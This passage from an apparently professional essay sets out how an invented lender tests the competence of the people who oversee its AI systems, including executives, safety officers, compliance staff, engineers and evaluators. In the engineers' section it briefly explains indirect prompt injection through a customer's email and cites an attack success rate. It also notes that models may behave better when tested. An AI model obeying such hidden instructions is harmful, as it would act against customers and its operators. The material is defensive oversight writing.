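Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, welcomed the update overall but called that section "thin" and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google (2026) gives some detail on governance in its annual report on responsible AI. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and a council of Google's senior managers and members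 of Alphabet's board complements the forum.

#### What the office-holders must know

Anthropic's governance section lists six duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer but no knowledge or experience that the officer must have. OpenAI's sections on responsibility and approval set no competence requirements either. Google describes its council by the rank of its members.

Anthropic states that its external reviewers need significant experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities and should know how such evaluations can mislead, for instance when a model behaves better because it is being trained or tested. They must also have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company could easily apply the first two requirements to the officer who approves the same reports.

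None of this suggests that the people now in these roles lack ability. These companies employ many of the world's leading specialists and have strong reasons to choose carefully. However, a board that must replace a safety officer quickly has a list of duties to give the successor but no published standard to help it reject an unsuitable candidate.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulators, by contrast, assess the person as well as the post. The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. The rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, defines the regime to include the allocation of responsibilities and the "fitness and propriety" of the people who hold them.

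Before appointing someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, a firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit, then apply to the regulator for approval and submit a statement of the candidate's responsibilities. The regulator considers the candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. It can interview the candidate and refuse the application. Once the person is approved, the firm must review their fitness at least once a year. If the firm breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can act against them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

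In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their money. In April 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, and in particular that the bank had enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The lender's executive could make the same mistake by accepting the scoring vendor's word that version 5 was safe.

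The case also shows a limit of the regime, since approval for a post did not prevent the failure. "Competence and capability" is a broad heading, and a regulator is likely to look more closely at a candidate's career than at their performance in any one activity. A candidate with thirty years in banking could satisfy it without ever having read an AI test report. In July 2025 the British government also consulted on reducing the number of posts that need advance approval.

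Even so, two features of the British regime are worth copying. The person's responsibilities are written down before the appointment, and someone outside the management team must agree that the person can carry them out. The lender is in the EU and outside the regime, but its risk committee could make that judgement about the head of lending.

### Executives and directors

The accountable executive accepts or refuses remaining risk. She also funds the safeguards, and she orders a stop when no safety officer can be reached or when the two disagree. These last two activities are not on the hazard list.

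| The executive can do this | Adequate evidence | Often accepted, but not adequate |
|---|---|---|
| State in each risk acceptance the harm, who would suffer it, the evidence, and what would make her withdraw approval | An assessor compares her last two acceptances with the files | Her signature in a risk register |
| Reject the one proposal in three that lacks test results for the applicants it is most likely to harm | A test with realistic proposals | Long service or a seat on the board |
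| Show money and staff hours for every safeguard that her acceptances rely on | Current budget and staff rota | A public commitment to responsible AI |
| Decide sensibly whether to suspend the scoring system, within 30 minutes, in three different situations | The timed exercise below | A written shutdown policy |
| Reach someone who can carry out a suspension at night | An unannounced telephone test | An up-to-date contact list |

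The third criterion addresses a common failure, in which a system's risk grows but nobody makes a new decision about it. Suppose the executive accepted the scoring system's risk because reviewers would examine every doubtful case. If she later halves the number of reviewers to save money, her earlier acceptance no longer applies to the system that is running.

Directors who only oversee the arrangements need to meet fewer criteria, but attending an annual AI briefing does not show that they can oversee them. One practical test is to give a director a board paper that reports the scoring system's overall accuracy but omits the results for separate groups of applicants. A competent director notices the omission and asks for the figures. As with Marsh's test, the director should also be given a complete paper, since some directors ask for more figures whatever they receive.

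#### The timed exercise

The lender's exercise begins at 3 p.m. on a Thursday, when the executive receives a one-page report from an evaluator. Since Monday the scoring system has refused 27 of 60 applicants with irregular incomes, when it normally refuses about 30 percent. One safety officer is on holiday and the other is on a flight. The executive has 30 minutes to decide what to do. She can phone colleagues, who answer her questions from scripts.

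Each day of full suspension adds 160 applications to the queue, because the lender receives 400 a day and its twenty reviewers can handle only 240 without the scoring system. After ten minutes, a sales manager calls and asks her to leave everything alone until Monday. He has no new information. The lender includes the call to see whether pressure alone changes her mind.

The figures in the report suggest a rise in the refusal rate but do not prove it. If the true rate were still 30 percent, 27 or more refusals out of 60 would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. But the evaluators may be watching many groups, and with 20 independent groups, the probability that at least one shows such a jump by chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. An executive doesn't have to do this calculation, but she should ask how many groups the evaluators looked at before they found this one.

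All three versions of the exercise begin with the same page, but they differ in what she learns if she asks what changed on Monday.

| What she can find out | Acceptable decision | Unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| A software release made the data feed record missing incomes as zero for all applicants | Suspend the system for everyone until the old feed is back and an evaluator has checked it | Let it run, or protect only the group in the report |
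| A comparison website began to send riskier applicants, and their files support the refusals | Let it run and ask for another check, or send this group to manual review | Suspend the system for everyone |
| Nobody can explain the change before the deadline | Send this group to manual review, or suspend the system for everyone, while the search continues | Let it run until someone finds the cause |

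Sending only this group to manual review would be wrong in the first version, where applicants outside the group are also receiving unfair refusals. The option is tempting in every version because it adds little work, about 15 applications a day for twenty reviewers.

An executive will fail the second version if she suspends the system whenever she sees a worrying chart, and will fail the third if she always waits for proof. Someone who guesses and has an even chance of making an acceptable choice each time would still pass all three about one time in eight, so the assessors also require the executive to say what she relied on and what would make her reverse the decision.

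A stop in the exercise angers no customers and loses nobody a bonus, so a pass is weaker evidence of the executive's nerve than of her judgement. The lender can partly make up for this by looking at what she does when a safety officer delays a profitable release.

### Safety officers

A safety officer needs enough knowledge to recognise a problem, enough independence to admit it and enough power to act on it. Older safety professions have described the required knowledge and independence in some detail.

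The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) comes from a group that four British professional bodies support, including the Institution of Engineering and Technology. An independent safety assessor judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them, separately from the people who design, build or run it. The framework divides the competence that this takes into three parts:

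- **Technical skill** includes analysing hazards, assessing a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) and checking what people say in interviews against records, measurements and observation.
- **Behaviour** includes forming a judgement, resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when one's independence is at risk.
- **Knowledge** covers the technology, the industry in which it operates, and the relevant law and standards.

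Assessors don't need to be able to perform every task they judge, but they should understand it. Under the framework, they should also know their own limits. When a team does the assessment, the team as a whole must be competent. This is helpful when assessing AI because few people know machine learning, consumer credit and safety engineering equally well.

The framework is weaker on evidence of competence. Like HSE, the working group does not accept training alone, but the evidence it suggests is mainly projects on a CV, training records, qualifications, publications and committee work. None of these shows that a person who has been active in the field also finds faults. The working group also observes that buyers of assessment services do not usually specify behavioural competences, which include the ability to withstand pressure. Buyers under commercial pressure have the most reason to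 test for that ability.

#### The NHS clinical safety officer

England's health service goes further by requiring professional registration. Its two standards for the safety of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software, both require a clinical safety officer. In the 2018 versions, this officer must be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician who is currently registered with a professional body, knows how to manage risk in clinical settings, and has training suited to the task.

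Professional registration gives the officer a duty that the employer cannot cancel. A nurse or doctor who approves an unsafe system to please a manager may have to answer to the professional regulator, which can end her career. She can also cite that risk when she refuses to approve a system. The lender's safety officers have no equivalent regulator, so their independence depends almost entirely on the lender.

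Registration as a clinician does not show that someone can assess AI. An excellent nurse may not know that a diagnostic model can perform well on average but badly on patients from one hospital. The separate requirements for risk knowledge and training have to cover this, and an assessor would still want to see the nurse find a fault in a real safety file.

#### Independence and the power to stop

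A bank's chief risk officer has a position similar to that of an AI safety officer. Under the Basel Committee's guidance for banks, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), this officer should lead an independent function with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) advises firms to consider appointing a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, depending on their size and complexity.

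These conditions describe the job more than the person, but they affect what a test of the person can show. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of releases may pass a test with seeded faults and still approve a doubtful release three months later. The lender therefore pays its safety officers no bonus for sales or releases, and only the risk committee can dismiss them.

| The safety officer can do this | Adequate evidence | Often accepted, but not adequate |
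|---|---|---|
| Reject all three faulty release files out of six, and no more than one sound file | Seeded-error test, continued with new files every quarter | A safety or governance certificate |
| Find a vendor's claim that the underlying results do not support | A vendor file with one unsupported claim | A fluent interview about AI risk |
| Suspend the scoring system within 15 minutes of a set alarm, without asking permission | A drill on a copy of the system, using the officer's own access | A job description that grants the power |
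| Keep to a decision under pressure from a senior manager who offers no new evidence, and change it when the evidence is good | Two role-played meetings and the record of past refusals | A signed declaration of independence |
| Pick out the questions that lie beyond her knowledge and name who could answer them | A mixed set of questions, some from outside her field | Her own rating of her expertise |

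Assessors need both meetings to judge the fourth criterion. In one, the manager tells the safety officer that the release has already slipped twice and that the board is watching. In the other, he brings a test result that properly answers her objection. An officer who refuses to approve the release in both meetings is stubborn rather than independent, and the builders will soon stop showing her their evidence.

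The record of past refusals also needs careful reading. An officer who has never rejected anything may be weak, or she may work with very careful builders. Seeded files help the assessor distinguish between these explanations, because the assessor knows how many of them the officer should have rejected.

### Compliance staff and auditors

Compliance staff decide which rules apply to each system, keep evidence of what the organisation did, and test whether its controls work. One person at the lender does all three. She checks other people's records under the original hazard list, and the lender now adds classifying new systems and uses to her activities.

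A classification error can remove a system from every later check. If the compliance officer fails to notice that the customer-service agent has started assessing creditworthiness, nobody will assign it competent overseers. The boundaries can also be unintuitive. The AI Act's high-risk category includes credit scoring but not systems that detect financial fraud, even when both use similar data about the same customers.

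| The compliance officer can do this | Adequate evidence | Often accepted, but not adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Identify all three high-risk uses among ten realistic descriptions, and mislabel no more than one other | A classification test written by an outside lawyer | Attendance at a course on the AI Act |
| Reconstruct within a day who approved a given change, and on what evidence | A trace of five changes that the assessor picks | Software that shows every record as complete |
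| Trigger a control and see whether people respond, such as the cap on payment changes | Her test log, with the time of each response | A copy of the policy that describes the control |
| Find at least nine of ten planted defects among 60 records, and report no more than two sound records as defective | Seeded-error test | A string of clean audit reports |
| Take an unwelcome finding to the risk committee | The history of a real finding, from discovery to correction | A reporting line on an organisation chart |

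Clean audit reports are particularly misleading evidence, because a report may be clean either because the organisation is well run or because the auditor missed its problems. Planting defects and checking whether the auditor finds them helps distinguish the two. Suitable defects for the lender would be an assessment that expired before a model update, a reviewer who marked her own test, and a contractor who still had access after his contract ended.

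A compliance officer cannot properly audit her own classifications, so the lender has an outside auditor check them once a year. The lender then needs a way to judge the auditor. In September 2025 the British government announced plans for a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who provide AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. In June 2026 the UK AI Assurance Consortium was responsible for that work. A shared standard would help buyers a good deal, because firms that need to buy expertise often struggle to recognise it. The ISA Working Group recommends that such firms hire a separate adviser to help choose the assessor.

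The European standard EN 18274:2026 covers the competence of professional AI ethicists, whose job is different from compliance. An ethicist could help the lender decide whether it is fair to give applicants a lower score when their incomes are irregular but not low. The compliance officer would then check whether the scoring system follows that decision. The lender is too small to employ an ethicist, but it could use the standard to choose a consultant. The consultant's advice would not be evidence that the lender's controls work.

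### One accountable person, or everyone's job

Naming a safety officer may lead everyone else to stop worrying about safety. An engineer who sees a strange result may assume the officer already knows about it, and a sales manager may push for any release the officer has not yet blocked. This can happen without bad faith, because people take the title to mean that safety is the officer's job.

A British parliamentary commission that examined the country's banks after the financial crisis concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime in 2020, most firms reported that it had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

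The case for one accountable person seems to be about making decisions, while the objection is about noticing problems. A decision such as suspending the scoring system is faster, and easier to examine later, when one person is responsible for it. Noticing problems works better with many people, because no officer sees every customer conversation or line of code. An organisation can give the decision to one person and still require everyone to report what they notice.

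Under the code of practice, executives pass parts of their responsibility down to the managers of particular products. Measure 8.3 counts it as a sign of a healthy culture when staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a report of non-compliance, but at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which protects staff when the officer is at fault.

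A survey measures how people feel about reporting, so the lender also checks what they do. It counts the warnings that reach its safety officers and records who sent them. If 28 of 30 warnings in a year came from the evaluators, whose job is to look for problems, the other departments would probably have stopped looking. Twice a year, the lender also plants a harmless but obvious error in an internal report and counts how many readers mention it.

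### The lender's three rows

The lender assessed the three roles in the autumn of 2026. The table shows one activity for each role. The lender, names and results are invented.

| Column | Accountable executive | AI safety officer | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | L. Brandt, head of lending | S. Novak | T. Reyes |
| Activity | Order a stop when no safety officer is available | Approve or reject the release of a change | Check samples of work and records |
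| Criterion | Acceptable decisions, with reasons, in all three versions of the exercise, each within 30 minutes | Rejects all three faulty files out of six, and no more than one sound file | Finds at least 9 of 10 planted defects among 60 records, and reports no more than 2 sound records |
| Evidence | 18 November 2026: three acceptable decisions, after 19, 24 and 41 minutes | 6 October 2026: rejected all three faulty files and one sound file | 21 October 2026: found 9 defects and reported 1 sound record |
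| Assessors | Chair of the risk committee and an outside specialist | Outside specialist | Outside auditor |
| Result | Minor shortfall | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
| Restriction | One safety officer must be reachable at all times | The second officer countersigns approvals | An outside auditor checks the classifications she makes |
| Action plan | Repeat with new versions by 31 January 2027 | Judge seeded files every quarter until the total reaches 20 faults | None |
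| Valid until | The repeat exercise | 6 October 2027, or a major change to the data feed | 21 October 2027, or a change in the list of high-risk uses |

Brandt exceeded the time limit in the version where nobody could explain the refusals. She rang the vendor and waited for an engineer to call back. At 50 applications an hour, the extra 11 minutes would have exposed about nine more applicants to a possible fault, and the lender could have reviewed their cases afterwards. The assessors therefore treated the delay as a minor shortfall and added a precaution.

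The precaution applies to the safety officers' rota and leaves Brandt's authority to stop the system unchanged. Removing that authority would have left nobody able to stop the system when both officers were absent, and a decision after 41 minutes is much better than none. In the repeat exercise, the vendor's engineer will again promise to call back, and the assessors will check whether Brandt sends the affected applications to manual review while she waits.

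## Engineers and evaluators

Executives and safety officers base their decisions on evidence that technical staff produce. At the lender, those staff are 45 software engineers and three evaluators. If their evidence is wrong, even a competent safety officer can approve a dangerous release for reasons that look good.

### Six activities and their criteria

Engineers in a deploying organisation choose a model, decide what it may access, and determine how the organisation would notice and undo a fault. They rarely train models. The table gives the lender's criteria, with invented numbers.

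| Activity | The engineer or evaluator can do this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and configure a model | Pick the model that makes fewer harmful errors in the lender's own past conversations, although its rival has better public test scores | Two prepared sets of results, and a written choice |
| Limit an agent's permissions | Remove all five unneeded permissions out of twelve, and leave the agent able to move a payment date | Work on a copy of the agent, followed by a simulated attack |
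| Design tests for the local use | Write tests that fail on at least four of five faulty versions and pass on the sound one | Versions that the evaluator has not seen before |
| Monitor live results | Report both real changes in eight weeks of figures, and no more than one chance movement | Past figures with two known changes |
| Change versions | Find at least four of the five kinds of case that a new version handles worse, before it affects a customer | A trial of the new version alongside the old one |
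| Roll back | End customers' exposure to a fault within 25 minutes and list everyone affected | A timed drill |

The permissions test includes an attack because a short list of permissions can still contain a dangerous one. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a customer's email. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a benchmark on which such attacks succeeded about 24 percent of the time against agents built on GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, so the rate may be quite different today. Limiting permissions helps whatever the rate, because an attacker cannot make an agent change bank details it has no access to.

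Evaluators should test whole tasks as well as single steps. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

To monitor a model, an evaluator has to distinguish two kinds of drift. In data drift, the applicants change, for example because a comparison website starts to send riskier ones. In concept drift, the relationship between an applicant's details and repayment changes. For example, a steady wage may stop predicting repayment after a large local employer announces closures. Data drift can show up in the applications within days, but concept drift may take months to appear because the lender has to wait to see who repays.

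Alenezi describes a cautious first stage for a version change, called shadow mode, in which the AI proposes actions and a person decides. The lender runs each new version in shadow mode alongside the old one, and an evaluator examines the cases where their proposals differ.

### Appendix 3.4 of the EU code of practice

Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice allocates responsibility among boards and executives. The code also describes the teams that test models for systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It does not bind the lender, but few official texts describe what an evaluator needs in as much detail.

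Under Appendix 3.4, Samwald and colleagues require an evaluation team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. They list three indicative qualifications, any of which can support a claim to that expertise or knowledge:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
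- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The appendix attaches conditions to the work as well:

- **Access** can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- **Information** covers the model's specifications, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
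- **Time** must be enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.
- **Resources** include enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Outside evaluators need the same support under Appendix 3.5, along with experience of evaluating models and suitable security arrangements.

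The conditions are most worth borrowing. A good evaluator with two days and no working copy of the system will produce a poor evaluation, and testing her under better conditions would not have predicted this. The lender gives its evaluators ten working days for a new scoring model and one day for a small change to the agent's instructions. It cannot expect a vendor to reveal a model's internal activations, but it can ask for the vendor's test results, a list of what changed and a separate copy to test. If the vendor refuses, the evaluators record which tests they couldn't run, so the safety officer knows what the evaluation didn't cover.

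The qualifications are less useful to a deployer. They suit a new field in which a regulator has to check teams from documents, and they make it harder to staff a team with people who have never evaluated anything. But three years in a field measures length of service, and years of experience predict job performance very poorly. Developing a widely used evaluation method is better evidence because other researchers have had a chance to find the method's faults. Still, ten people may have developed it together, and their work on it doesn't show that any one of them can spot a fault in someone else's test.

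The lender tests for that directly by giving an evaluator a report which concludes that the customer-service agent never promises unauthorised concessions. The test software had cut off every answer after 40 words, before the agent reached any promise. The evaluator must use the logs to find the reason for the perfect score, which someone with a doctorate could easily miss.

### Why one score per person misleads

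Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a single level of expertise hides the differences that matter in safety work. The paper describes competence as a vector, a list of separate values, with five dimensions:

**C** = ⟨D, S, E, C, J⟩

- **D, domain knowledge,** is an understanding of how the system works and how failures spread through it.
- **S, standards expertise,** covers the applicable standards and approval procedures.
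- **E, operational experience,** comes from investigating incidents and seeing how systems fail in practice.
- **C, contextual understanding,** means recognising that the same fault can be trivial in one setting and severe in another.
- **J, judgment,** is the ability to estimate likelihood and severity, developed by comparing past predictions with what happened.

People who are strong in one dimension tend to be strong in the others, but a compliance specialist may know a standard by heart and still not recognise a new kind of failure. Few people are strong in all five, so Siddique considers the combined profile of a team.

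Suppose the lender scores its three evaluators from 0 to 4 on each dimension and wants each dimension to have at least one evaluator who scores 3 or higher. The people, scale and scores are invented.

| | Domain | Standards | Experience | Context | Judgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Okafor | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Petit | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |
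| Highest in team | 4 | 4 | **2** | **2** | 4 | |

The table's columns show that no evaluator has enough experience of real failures or enough understanding of what an error means to different applicants. A matrix with one score per person would hide both gaps, because each evaluator averages a solid 3.0.

Suppose Petit leaves and Haddad joins from the complaints department, with scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 2. The team's highest score is now 4 in every column, but a manager who hired by average would have rejected Haddad because hers is only 2.4.

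The lender should also look at the second-highest score in each column. When Haddad is on holiday, the highest scores for experience and context both drop to 2, so it makes sense for Okafor to sit in on complaint investigations until he reaches 3 in both.

In this check, the highest score counts only if the person who holds it takes part in the work and the others listen to her. The scores also need evidence, like any other entry in the map, and a manager's memory is not enough. To score judgment, the lender could compare an evaluator's past predictions about releases with what later happened.

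### How AI help could narrow a safety analysis

Siddique's main argument concerns a safety engineer who starts from an AI-generated list of hazards. She may check every entry correctly and still overlook a hazard that is missing from the list. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms:

- **Framing:** The AI's categories shape what she looks for. A list organised around prediction errors gives her little reason to think about an applicant who cannot understand the refusal letter.
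- **Attention:** Checking entries is a bounded task with visible progress, so it takes time from the open-ended search for missing ones.
- **Confidence:** If she finds a hazard that the AI did not list, she may doubt herself and drop it.
- **Time:** Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

In the model, these effects multiply. Suppose the engineer alone would find 85 percent of the hazards and the AI alone would find 65 percent. Siddique assumes that framing leaves her with 80 percent of her ability to find what the AI missed, attention with 30 percent of that, confidence with 70 percent and time pressure with 60 percent. Together they leave about 10 percent (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). The expected share of hazards found is then

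0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer and the AI together would find fewer hazards than the engineer alone. Other ways of working do better in the same model:

| Way of working | Expected share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts the list, then one engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
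| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer writes a list first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

This analysis is theoretical. Siddique chose the values to illustrate moderate effects and states that they are "not empirically measured" in safety engineering. The closest evidence the paper cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The experiment makes the harm plausible but does not establish the four mechanisms or their size.

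The result depends heavily on how much of her ability to find what the AI missed the engineer loses when she reviews its draft. If she again finds 85 percent of hazards alone and the AI finds 65 percent, reviewing the draft beats working alone as long as she keeps more than about 67 percent of that ability. If she keeps all of it, the two together find 95 percent. The assumption about attention also seems too pessimistic, since it treats an engineer with 30 percent of the search time as finding only 30 percent as much, while people usually find the obvious hazards first.

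The paper gives 74 percent as the AI ability at which reviewing a draft stops doing harm, but its own formula gives about 84 percent. It also compares one reviewer with three independent analysts. Under the same formula, three reviewers of an AI draft would find about 73 percent of the hazards, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The model counts only real hazards found, so listing imaginary ones carries no penalty.

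I would still adopt the order that does best in the table, because it takes little effort and the case for it does not depend on the exact numbers. The lender's evaluators write their own hazard list for each new use before they open the AI's list. To test whether an evaluator can notice what a draft leaves out, an assessor removes four known hazards from an AI-generated list and asks the evaluator to review it. The evaluator must name at least three of the four.

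### When agents write the code

During 2026 coding assistants took over writing most of the lender's code. An engineer now describes a change, and a coding agent edits the files, runs the tests and submits the result. This can produce far more code than anyone is used to reading. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) cites a developer who submitted 164 agent-written changes in three days, compared with 176 they wrote themselves over the previous three years.

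Alenezi's framework pairs each skill that engineers need with an observable sign of it, such as turning a vague request into testable conditions or catching output that is plausible but wrong. It is a synthesis of other research and does not test whether these signs predict good work. They are specific enough to become criteria, however, and the lender uses four:

- **Specify:** Given the request "treat blank incomes fairly", the engineer writes acceptance tests that reject all three wrong solutions the assessor has prepared.
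- **Review:** The engineer finds planted defects in agent-written changes without rejecting many sound ones.
- **Explain:** The engineer explains any part of an approved change that the assessor picks, without asking the agent.
- **Refuse:** The engineer splits or sends back a change that is too large to review in the time available.

#### What is known about review skill

Seniority is a poor substitute for testing these skills. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed another 14 at work. Of those surveyed, 99.1 percent had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1 percent agreed that an AI had solved a problem in a way they could not explain afterwards. How well developers understood code depended on whether they had written it or shared the team's conventions,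 not on seniority. Those who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. These are recollections from one country, and they cannot show that careful reading caused the difference.

Job titles can also bias assessments. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code under different labels. The engineers rated the code and its author higher when the label gave a senior title, but a note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. The lender therefore removes names and titles from the work its assessors mark. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one, though such a rule doesn't ensure that the comment is useful.

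It is unclear whether telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code makes them more effective. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 developers did better at checking and repairing code when they knew its origin. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, who spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written, up to 60 percent longer when it was complex, but did not read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found.

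*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 385 developers. The label had no clear effect, but greater complexity led people to accept more incorrect changes. This is the main reason for the lender's criterion on refusing large changes. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, 55.2 percent said their own reasoning through critical cases was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 percent for a human-written one. An assessor can test this reasoning by asking the engineer to choose the critical cases and work through them aloud.

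#### Can an AI reviewer replace the engineer?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents can replace human reviewers for most code changes. He says that people approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their review offers only the appearance of assurance, and that they cannot review code as fast as agents write it. He would have independent agents review routine changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

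His criticism of human review is persuasive, but recent tests do not support relying on an AI reviewer alone. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes, 55 of which were wrong but passed the standard tests. The models accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes in the best setting and 78 percent in the worst. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the authors work for a company that uses AI reviewers in its own product, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

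Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best of their AI reviewers, which used older models, detected about a third of known defects. One commercial product's comments were useful 78 percent of the time, but it found only 8.1 percent of the defects. A human colleague who leaves helpful remarks on style could also miss most defects, so the lender does not accept a history of good review comments as evidence that someone finds them.

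Neither study had people review the same changes, so they do not show whether people or AI are better reviewers. An organisation can find out by giving its engineers and its AI reviewer the same planted defects. For example, an engineer might miss 30 percent of the defects and the AI 45 percent. If their errors are independent, about 14 percent will get past both. If the AI misses every defect that the engineer misses, 30 percent will get past both, and adding the AI review will not have caught any more defects. Changes to the lender's data feed would still have a human reviewer under Monperrus's own exception for high-risk changes.

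### What the map records when an agent does the work

A coding agent cannot hold a role in the competence map, because it cannot answer for the result. The row keeps the name of the person who directs the agent and approves its work. It also needs some details that a row for unaided work would not:

- the agent and the version of its underlying model
- the version of the instruction file that it loads automatically
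- the systems and data it may read or change
- its own results on the planted defects, if the lender relies on it as a reviewer
- the changes to any of these that would trigger reassessment

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, on several measures, code quality differs more between coding agents than between agents and people, so it matters which agent was used. The instruction file belongs in the record because an error in it can affect every change the agent makes. Latif and colleagues found that teams write such files but rarely check them.

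Each change should have a record of who specified it, which parts the agent wrote, what people altered afterwards and who approved it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends linking a label on AI-written code to later human modifications, partly so that a team can reconstruct an incident. It also warns that the label itself verifies nothing, and that reviewers may stop noticing it when nearly every change has one.

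### The lender's engineering row

K. Lindgren maintains the scoring system's data feed. Her assessment has two parts.

For the first exercise, the assessors give her ten changes to the feed. An agent wrote the code and the tests, and all the tests pass. In six of the ten, the assessors have planted a defect in the test suite, so that the tests would also pass on faulty code. One test should confirm that the feed marks a missing income as unknown, but it checks only that the feed returns a value, so it would pass even if the feed returned zero. A good way to find such a defect is mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the code to see whether any test fails. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that AI-generated tests can run and pass yet be weak at detecting faults.

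The other part is a rollback drill on a copy of the system. Lindgren has 25 minutes to end customers' exposure to a fault, confirm with test cases that she has done so, and list everyone affected. At 50 applications an hour, about 21 people would apply in that time, few enough for the credit reviewers to recheck the same day. The three versions of the drill have different solutions:

| What has happened | What Lindgren should do |
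|---|---|
| The latest release of the feed records missing incomes as zero | Restore the previous release |
| The same fault, but the previous release cannot read the new format of stored records | Ask a safety officer to suspend scoring, then prepare a correction |
| The supplier has replaced the model behind the customer-service agent and withdrawn the old one | Ask an agent operator to stop the agent |

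An engineer who has practised only the first version might restore an old release that makes matters worse. Lindgren does not need new approval to restore a release that a safety officer has already approved, because waiting for a signature would leave the fault in place. But she must tell the officer at once.

| Column | Reviewing agent-written changes | Rolling back |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | K. Lindgren, change builder | K. Lindgren, change builder |
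| Criterion | Finds at least 5 of 6 defective test suites, including the one for missing incomes, and rejects no more than 1 of 4 sound ones | Ends exposure, confirms it and lists everyone affected within 25 minutes, in all three versions |
| Context | Data feed; current coding agent and instruction file; one working day; AI tools allowed | Copy of the live systems; her own access; no warning of the fault |
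| Evidence | 24 November 2026: found 5, including missing incomes, and rejected 1 sound suite | 26 November 2026: ended exposure after 11, 19 and 8 minutes, but one list was incomplete |
| Assessors | S. Novak, AI safety officer, and an engineer from another team | The same two |
| Result | Meets the criterion | Minor shortfall |
| Restriction | A second engineer countersigns her reviews | An evaluator checks the list after any rollback |
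| Action plan | Review seeded changes every quarter until the total reaches 20 defects | Repeat one version by 31 January 2027 |
| Valid until | 24 November 2027, or a change of coding agent or its model | The repeat drill |

The countersignature is there for the same reason as in Novak's own row: the test contained too few defects to rule out luck.

Lindgren fell short in the version she repaired in 11 minutes. She listed the applications that the faulty feed had sent to reviewers but forgot those that the system had refused automatically. The feed was working again, but in a real incident those applicants would have remained wrongly refused.

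## Operators and human overseers

After engineers release a system, the people who use and monitor it are often the last who can stop a wrong decision before it reaches a customer. At the lender, these people are the 20 credit reviewers and 14 service staff.

### Using a system and overseeing it

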